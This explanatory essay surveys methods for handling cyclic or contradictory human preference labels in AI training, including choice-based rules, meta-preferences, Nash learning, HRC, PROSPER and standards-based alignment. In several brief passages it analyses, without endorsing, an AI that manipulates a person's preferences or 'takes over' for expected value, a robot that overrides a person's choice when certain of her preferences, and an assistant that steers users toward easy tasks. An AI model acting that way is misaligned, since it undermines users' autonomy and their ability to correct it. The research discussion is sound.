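After three sessions, half the ranking is left. A beats C and D every time, so neither can be the best answer, but the remaining ranking doesn't determine whether A or B is better.

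Surviving comparisons can still form a circle if the labeller only compares two answers at a time. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who chooses a over b, b over c and c over a. None of these choices reverses, so all three survive. If she then picks a from all three options, she has chosen a once when c was available and c once when a was available, so the comparison between a and c drops out, leaving a over b and b over c. Asking about the full set always breaks the circle, because she has already rejected each option in favour of another, and picking it now reverses that choice. A developer can therefore remove a three-way cycle from the labels with one extra question.

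Bernheim and Rangel prove that their rule settles as many comparisons as possible without ever ranking another option in a set above the one a person picked from it.

Because of this caution, the careless session in the table wiped out the whole ranking. Bernheim and Rangel allow choices to be excluded if the person was confused or manipulated when making them, but someone then has to decide which choices those are, which again requires identifying mistakes. They ask for an explicit justification for each exclusion.

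Someone also has to decide which features belong to the option and which belong to the setting in which a person chooses. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if someone else made the choice for that person. A red car stays red whoever picks it, so its colour belongs to the option. The time of the person's choice wouldn't carry over, so it belongs to the setting. By this test, an answer's position on a labeller's screen is part of the setting, while its reading level is part of the option.

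For AI training, a bigger problem is that most datasets contain only one label per pair. A comparison that nobody repeated can't reverse, so this method always keeps it, but it can easily drop a pair that labellers judged ten times. The resulting ranking would then depend on which pairs the developers happened to repeat. If every pair is repeated equally often, though, this seems the safest of the methods so far, because it doesn't invent a preference where the person's answers give none.

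### Letting people's views about themselves decide

People also have preferences about their own preferences, known as meta-preferences. A labeller might choose a flattering answer over a frank one in seven comparisons out of ten, but say that she doesn't want flattery to sway her. Stuart Armstrong, one of the two researchers who proved the impossibility result, has proposed using meta-preferences to settle conflicts between a person's other preferences. The developer would then keep the three choices in favour of frankness and treat the other seven as mistakes. This approach is attractive because the labeller herself supplies the assumption about what counts as a mistake.

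It is unclear how much her statement should count. If it is one more label, flattery still leads by seven to four, but treating it as a rule would override all seven choices of flattery. The developer could ask her which she intends, but her reply would be another view about her own preferences, and those views might conflict too. For example, she may want a chatbot that improves her judgement and also one that doesn't lecture her about her tastes.

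Meta-preferences aren't especially stable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which people judged their values differently depending on question order, and others in which people overlooked their own biases. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants often kept choices that broke rules they had endorsed. People may also describe the preferences they would like to be known for. For example, a labeller who says she always wants the full technical explanation may be happier with the short version she keeps choosing.

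Taking her statement as sincere is itself a normative assumption, though a more attractive one than most. The assumption works best when the statement is specific and she repeats it on another day. "Ignore which answer came first" meets these conditions more easily than "give me what a wiser person would want".

### Correction as an excuse

Conitzer and colleagues warn that developers could use corrections for supposed irrationality to get rid of inconvenient feedback. Suppose labellers keep marking down answers that recommend a company's paid service. The company could call this a bias against advertising, estimate its size and subtract it, using the same mathematics that corrects for a preference for the first answer on the screen. Even a filter that looks neutral can change the result considerably, as removing inconsistent raters did in PluriHarms.

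A trained system could have a similar incentive. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that can leave a person alone or manipulate her into wanting something easy to provide. Suppose it assigns a 98% probability to her original preferences being the ones that count, and 2% to the manipulated ones counting as her own. Leaving her alone is worth 10 by her original preferences, while satisfying the manipulated ones would be worth 1,000. Manipulating her is then worth 0.02 × 1,000 = 20 on average, even if it achieves nothing by her original preferences, so a machine that maximizes average value will manipulate her. If she is already irrational, the machine has a further reason to take over, because it can pursue her original preferences better than she does.

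Developers can limit the first kind of abuse by choosing the rule for corrections before they see which answers it would change, and by keeping the original labels so that others can repeat the analysis. They should also count how many corrections favour each side. Correcting for a preference for whichever answer appears first on the screen should affect both sides about equally if the order was random. If nearly all the corrections turn criticism of the company's product into approval, an outsider should read the original criticism before anyone trains on the corrected labels.

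## Training without a single consistent ranking

A developer who corrects labels has to decide which answers to overrule. Training on the contradictory answers unchanged avoids that decision but requires an objective that doesn't depend on a consistent ranking.

### A policy that no rival beats

A reward model scores each answer separately. A preference model instead takes two answers and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Its predictions don't have to fit any ranking, so it can represent a cycle exactly.

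When preferences form a cycle, every answer in it loses to another, so there is no best answer to train towards. Developers can instead look for a policy (the probabilities with which a language model gives each answer) that wins at least half the time on average against every other policy. Such a policy always exists, and voting theorists call it a maximal lottery. Game theorists call it the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two players each submit an answer and people pick the winner. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* credits Munos and colleagues with bringing this idea to language models in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*.

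Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time:

| Policy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 90% | 40% |
| Always B | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Always C | 60% | 30% | 50% |
| A 2/7, B 1/7, C 4/7 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The last row is the equilibrium. In a three-way cycle, each answer's share is proportional to the winner's margin above 50% in the comparison between the other two answers. That margin is 20 points in the comparison without A, 10 in the one without B and 40 in the one without C.

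If each pair is compared equally often, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first, C second and B third, because A wins 65% of its comparisons, C 45% and B 40%. A's reward is about 0.55 higher than C's. With OpenAI's penalty of β = 0.02, the ideal trained model would give A almost every time, although 60% of people prefer C to A.

The equilibrium avoids one problem with an ordinary fit, whose ranking can depend on how often people compared each pair. In the earlier cycle of three 70% majorities, collecting fewer comparisons of one pair was enough to put a particular answer first. The equilibrium for that cycle gives each answer a probability of one third, regardless of the number of comparisons. Fewer comparisons of a pair only make the estimate for that pair less precise.

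But the equilibrium is also a voting rule, and it isn't always better than the Bradley-Terry fit. Suppose again that six of ten labellers rank three answers A, B, C and the other four rank them B, C, A. The Bradley-Terry fit puts B first, while the equilibrium always gives A, because a majority prefers A to each of the others. Four people then always get their least favourite answer, which B would have avoided because nobody ranked it last. Like the Bradley-Terry fit, the equilibrium also ignores how much a choice matters to each person, so the college-advice chatbot would still leave out the Pell Grant.

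Developers can approach the equilibrium through self-play. In each round, the language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the preference model estimates how often each would beat the others. Training then raises the probability of the answers that win more than half the time. If A, B and C start with equal shares, A wins 60% of the time and becomes more common. Once A is more than twice as common as B, C wins more than half the time and its share starts to grow.

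According to Zhang and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved that simple self-play finds the equilibrium efficiently. Such proofs often cover the average of the models from all rounds, because the individual models may keep cycling. The proof in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* also covers this average, but the paper's experiments test single models after two or three rounds.

### Whether people want a lottery

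In the example, one user in seven gets B, although 90% of people prefer A to B. Surprisingly, if A beat B 99% of the time instead of 90%, A's equilibrium share would fall from 29% to 25%, because less A would be needed to offset B's wins over C. C's share would rise from 57% to 62%.

A lottery makes most sense when the cycle comes from several people with different but consistent rankings. If three people each have a different favourite and the system can't identify who is asking, giving each answer a third of the time treats them equally. If it can, it should give each person her own favourite. If the cycle comes from one person whose ranking changes with the day of the week, the system should find out the day and use that day's ranking.

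Drawing lots does little to help the academic with circular preferences among three contracts. Before the draw, she doesn't prefer any of the contracts to the lottery, since each beats one contract and loses to another. But once she has drawn contract A, she would rather have C. Her original problem returns, and the equilibrium gives her software agent no reason to refuse the dean's next offer.

A lottery also doesn't reliably reflect indecision. With only two answers, the equilibrium puts all the probability on the one the majority prefers, even if that majority is only 51%.

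### Keeping the ranking and the circle

HodgeRank splits people's preferences into scores and a circular remainder, then ranks the options by the scores alone. HRC, the preference model in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, learns both parts and adds them to predict each comparison. The example above shows how such a split works when the strength of each preference is measured in log odds:

| Preference | Strength | From the scores | From the circle |
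|---|---|---|---|
| A over B (90%) | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| B over C (70%) | 0.85 | −0.30 | 1.15 |
| C over A (60%) | 0.41 | −0.74 | 1.15 |

The scores alone would rank the answers A, C, B. Adding the circular part restores all three original preferences.

A neural network can't store a separate number for every pair of possible answers, so HRC gives each answer a reward and a position on a circle. In the circular part, an answer beats those less than half a turn ahead of it and loses to those less than half a turn behind. Three answers spaced a third of a turn apart therefore form a cycle. The network also adjusts the strength of the circular part for each prompt.

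An earlier method, the General Preference Model (GPM), gives answers positions but no separate rewards. If the positions lie on a single circle, GPM can't represent a cycle of three answers together with a fourth that beats them all. To beat all three, the fourth answer would need them to lie within the half turn ahead of it, but answers that form a cycle never fit within half a turn. HRC can represent this case by giving the fourth answer a high reward.

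In a test of this case with artificial preferences, both kinds of model first learned which answer always won, which raised their accuracy from 50% to about 75%, and then began to learn the cycle. HRC finished the first stage faster and ended up more accurate than a GPM with two circles. A GPM with one circle failed to learn the cycle.

The gains on ordinary data were small. On RewardBench 2, where a model picks the best of four answers, the best version of HRC scored 57.6% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 56.4% for GPM and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the scores were 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. These differences may have little to do with cycles, because most of the questions have one correct answer. Removing one of HRC's components improved the average score in three of 12 tests, once by 0.6 points, so much of a 0.9-point lead could be chance.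 The researchers also emphasize HRC's lead on questions with several correct answers, but for the larger model, the percentages are consistent with a lead of one question, 76 correct out of 102 compared with 75.

The split is also imperfect in practice. The circular part contains no ranking only if the answers' positions average out to the centre of the circle. In a trained model, the average was about half the radius from the centre, and the researchers acknowledge that the circular part may have absorbed some of the ranking. A developer therefore can't use the size of the circular part to measure how much people contradict themselves.

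To train language models, the researchers combined HRC with a form of self-play that introduces the circular part gradually. In round t, this method multiplies the score part by 1 + 1/√t and the circular part by 1 − 1/√t. The circular part therefore has no weight in the first round and 42% of its full weight in the third, when the score part has 158%.

On Arena-Hard, this method had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for self-play with a Bradley-Terry model. With a larger language model, the win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 38.4% before training to 48.8% with Bradley-Terry and 52.2% with HRC. Most of the improvement therefore didn't depend on representing cycles. GPT models judged all these comparisons.

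HRC adds little computation to scoring. It processes each answer once and produces three numbers instead of one, whereas a model that processes answers in pairs needs 45 comparisons for ten answers.

### Cycles that come from several criteria

If people's preferences form a cycle because they merge accuracy, clarity and tone into one verdict, a developer can keep the criteria separate. Zhang and colleagues do this in *Back to Blackwell* and look for a policy that does well whichever criterion people use to judge it.

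Ordinary self-play doesn't work for this goal. Suppose answer X always wins on accuracy and answer Y always wins on readability. A policy gives each answer half the time, and a rival can choose both an answer and a criterion. If the rival chooses Y and readability, the policy loses when it gives X and ties when it gives Y, so its win rate is 25%, counting a tie as half a win. No policy can guarantee more. But if the rival has to commit to an answer first, the policy can copy it and get a 50% win rate on both criteria. With a single criterion, the order of play makes no difference, and the proofs for self-play depend on this.

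Zhang and colleagues simplify the problem by keeping the rival close to the language model's starting point. A formula then gives the rival's best policy, which is the starting model with more weight on the answers that the trained model has trouble beating, so developers don't need to train a second language model as the rival. For each prompt, the method, PROSPER, finds the criterion on which the current model does worst and trains the model to improve on it.

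They tested PROSPER on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using a checklist of criteria that a larger model had written for each prompt. Another language model judged the answers during training. They also trained two simplified versions. One used a single overall verdict in place of the separate criteria, and the other compared answers only with those of the starting model. GPT-5 mini judged the results:

| Training | Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted for length |
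|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 44.2 | 37.1 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum of checklist scores | 42.5 | 43.9 | 41.4 | 17.2 |
| One overall verdict | 44.2 | 42.0 | 55.3 | 38.2 |
| Starting model as fixed rival | 47.6 | 45.5 | 51.2 | 33.6 |
| PROSPER | 49.2 | 46.1 | 55.4 | 37.6 |

The most informative comparison is with the fixed-rival version. An answer's win rate against a fixed rival is a single number, so each criterion ranks answers without cycles. Letting the rival adapt added 0.6 to 1.6 points on Arena-Hard and about 4 on AlpacaEval. Using separate criteria helped on Arena-Hard but made almost no difference on AlpacaEval. PROSPER lowered the average score on five other benchmarks from 72.6 to 71.7.

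The judge scored each pair of answers five times on every checklist item, so a ten-item checklist requires at least 50 judgements per pair.

Training on whichever checklist item the model does worst on avoids setting weights, and a duplicate item doesn't count twice. But if that item is trivial, it still matters as much as an important one would. The objective therefore depends on which items the larger model happened to include.

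### What a forced choice hides

All these methods still treat each comparison as evidence about which answer is better. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue that some options are unranked, and that forcing a choice between them makes reasonable people look unreliable.

The argument concerns a robot that learns a person's preferences from her choices and can then act on its own, do nothing or let her decide. If she always chooses what is best by her own standards and the robot is uncertain what that is, letting her decide is always its best option. But if she makes mistakes and the robot is certain what she prefers, it never lets her decide, because her mistakes could only make the outcome worse.

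Suppose a rater compares two answers to a medical question. Answer X scores 8 for detail and 3 for reassurance, while Y scores 4 and 6. She has no fixed rate for trading detail against reassurance, so she can't rank them. If she has to choose, she settles on a weight between 0 and 1 for detail, gives the rest to reassurance, and picks X if the weight for detail is above 3/7. If that weight averages 0.5 and varies between occasions with a standard deviation of 0.1, she chooses X about 76% of the time.

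She has made no mistake in these choices, and whenever one answer is better on both qualities, she chooses it. A robot that fits one set of scores to her choices could still conclude that X is worth 5.5, that Y is worth 5, and that she makes a mistake 24% of the time. If it is certain of this, it calculates that letting her decide would lower the average score by 0.12 points, so it gives her X without asking.

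Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that two options are incomparable. The robot then learns a separate score for each of two qualities and treats one option as better than another only if it scores higher on both. They prove that if the person is rational, the robot then has no better action than letting her decide.

This result is weaker than it may seem. When X and Y are unranked, giving her X without asking also isn't worse than letting her decide, so the robot doesn't have to ask. Nor does allowing incomparable options protect an error-prone person from a robot that is certain what she wants. And a robot that accounts for its uncertainty may let her decide even if it learned from forced choices. In 1,000 simulations with noisy forced choices, a robot with a single best estimate of the person's preferences never let her decide, while robots that modelled their uncertainty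 sometimes did. Most of the protection therefore seems to come from the robot's uncertainty. The stronger reason to record incomparability is that it describes people accurately, which is enough to justify offering the option.

### Recognizing a hard choice

Even if people could report incomparable options, an AI system might not recognize such options in a new situation. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that current AI agents can't recognize them because their developers design them to optimize. His main example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. A slightly better chance of helping the war effort wouldn't settle the matter for him, as it would if the options were equally good.

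A system that adds up weighted objectives gives each option one number, so it always finds either a winner or an exact tie. Other systems list every option that can't be improved on one objective without doing worse on another. Such a list doesn't identify hard choices either, because it can include two options when one is obviously better. In Wang's example, the objectives are humanity and dessert, and the list includes both preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake.

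Chatbots are a harder case for this argument because they can readily describe a choice as hard. Wang replies that a chatbot only predicts what a decision-maker would say and doesn't weigh the options itself. That reply matters less to a developer, who mainly needs the system to flag the choices that really are hard. Wang accepts that a model could in principle learn this from human labels, but doubts that enough labellers could reliably tell incomparability from equality or uncertainty.

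He also suggests a design that could recognize hard choices. The system would contain several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently. If they all rank the same option highest, the system prefers it, and if their rankings differ, it treats the choice as hard. In the medical example, suppose three models give detail a weight of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. The first ranks answer Y higher, and the other two rank answer X higher. Raising Y's scores on both objectives by 0.1 changes none of these rankings, so the system passes the same test as Sartre's student. Raising both scores by 2 makes all three models rank Y higher.

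Wang hasn't tested this design, and its results depend on the range of weights. If the lowest weight were 0.45, all three models would rank X higher and the system would detect no difficulty. Models can also disagree because they were trained on too little data. A developer could distinguish the two causes by collecting more labels, which should reduce disagreement due to missing data but not disagreement about how much weight to give detail.

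### What to do when options are unranked

The first step is to rule out any option that is worse than another in every respect. According to Wang, the system can then ask a person, pick one of the remaining options arbitrarily, or revise its own objectives until it has a preference.

Asking is best when the choice matters and there is time. A chatbot can also give both answers and explain the trade-off. But a self-driving car can't hand control to its passenger every time it has to balance comfort against speed. Picking at random is fine for small matters, such as whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but it would be a poor way to settle the student's choice.

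The third possibility resembles how people come to care more about one side of a hard choice as they think about it. Wang sees no current technology that does this as people do, and he is unsure whether anyone should build it, because a system that can change its objectives might change them in ways nobody wants. For now, asking or picking seems safer. A system that faces a series of related choices also needs to remember which options it has turned down. Otherwise, it could make trades that leave it with something worse, as in the money pumps against incomplete preferences.

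Leaving some options unranked may make a system safer. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) consider an assistant whose reward depends on the user's current instruction. If it can earn 10 points on an easy task and 4 on a hard one, maximizing its total over time gives it a reason to persuade the user to assign easy tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving the assistant a complete ranking of outcomes under any fixed series of instructions, but no ranking between outcomes under different series. It would then do each task well without preferring one task to another. They build on a proposal by Thornley and acknowledge that it is unclear how to train a large system this way.

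### Standards in place of preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether preferences should be the target of training. They think people construct their preferences from their values and reasons. A record that someone preferred A to B omits the reasons, so it gives little guidance when that person's preferences change, conflict or don't cover the case at hand.

One proposal is to train AI systems to meet standards suited to their social roles, like the standards people expect a good teacher or doctor to meet. A general-purpose chatbot would aim to be a good assistant, and the people it affects would negotiate what that means. If a labeller prefers a flattering answer on Monday and a frank one on Thursday, the developer would ask whether a good assistant flatters people, without having to work out which preference is real.

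Labellers who rate how well an answer follows the instructions are already judging its quality as a response, rather than reporting what they want overall. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single reward can work for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people know roughly how to balance cost against comfort or correctness against length. They object to using such a reward across a person's whole life.

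A shared standard could remove contradictions that arise because labellers understand a word such as "helpful" differently. But somebody has to write the standard, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ask whose judgements should count. They favour agreement among those affected over adding up everyone's preferences, and they want separate standards for different systems. Separate standards leave less to disagree about, because people can agree on what a maths tutor should do even if they disagree about how to live.

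Asking people about standards can still produce the contradictions that developers hoped to avoid. Answers can change with the wording of the question, and majority votes can form a cycle. Standards can also conflict. Wang objects that norms for a role can lead to incomparable options. A good medical assistant should be honest and avoid causing needless distress, but those duties may conflict when a patient asks about her chances of survival. OpenAI's labellers faced a similar conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness.

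Wang also worries that relying on standards would give experts more influence than ordinary users, whose choices are plentiful and easy to collect. Open negotiation could reduce that problem but would take more time. Developers would still have to train a model to follow the result. If they fit a single reward to judgements based on written principles, as in Constitutional AI, the reward will include trade-offs between conflicting principles that nobody chose.
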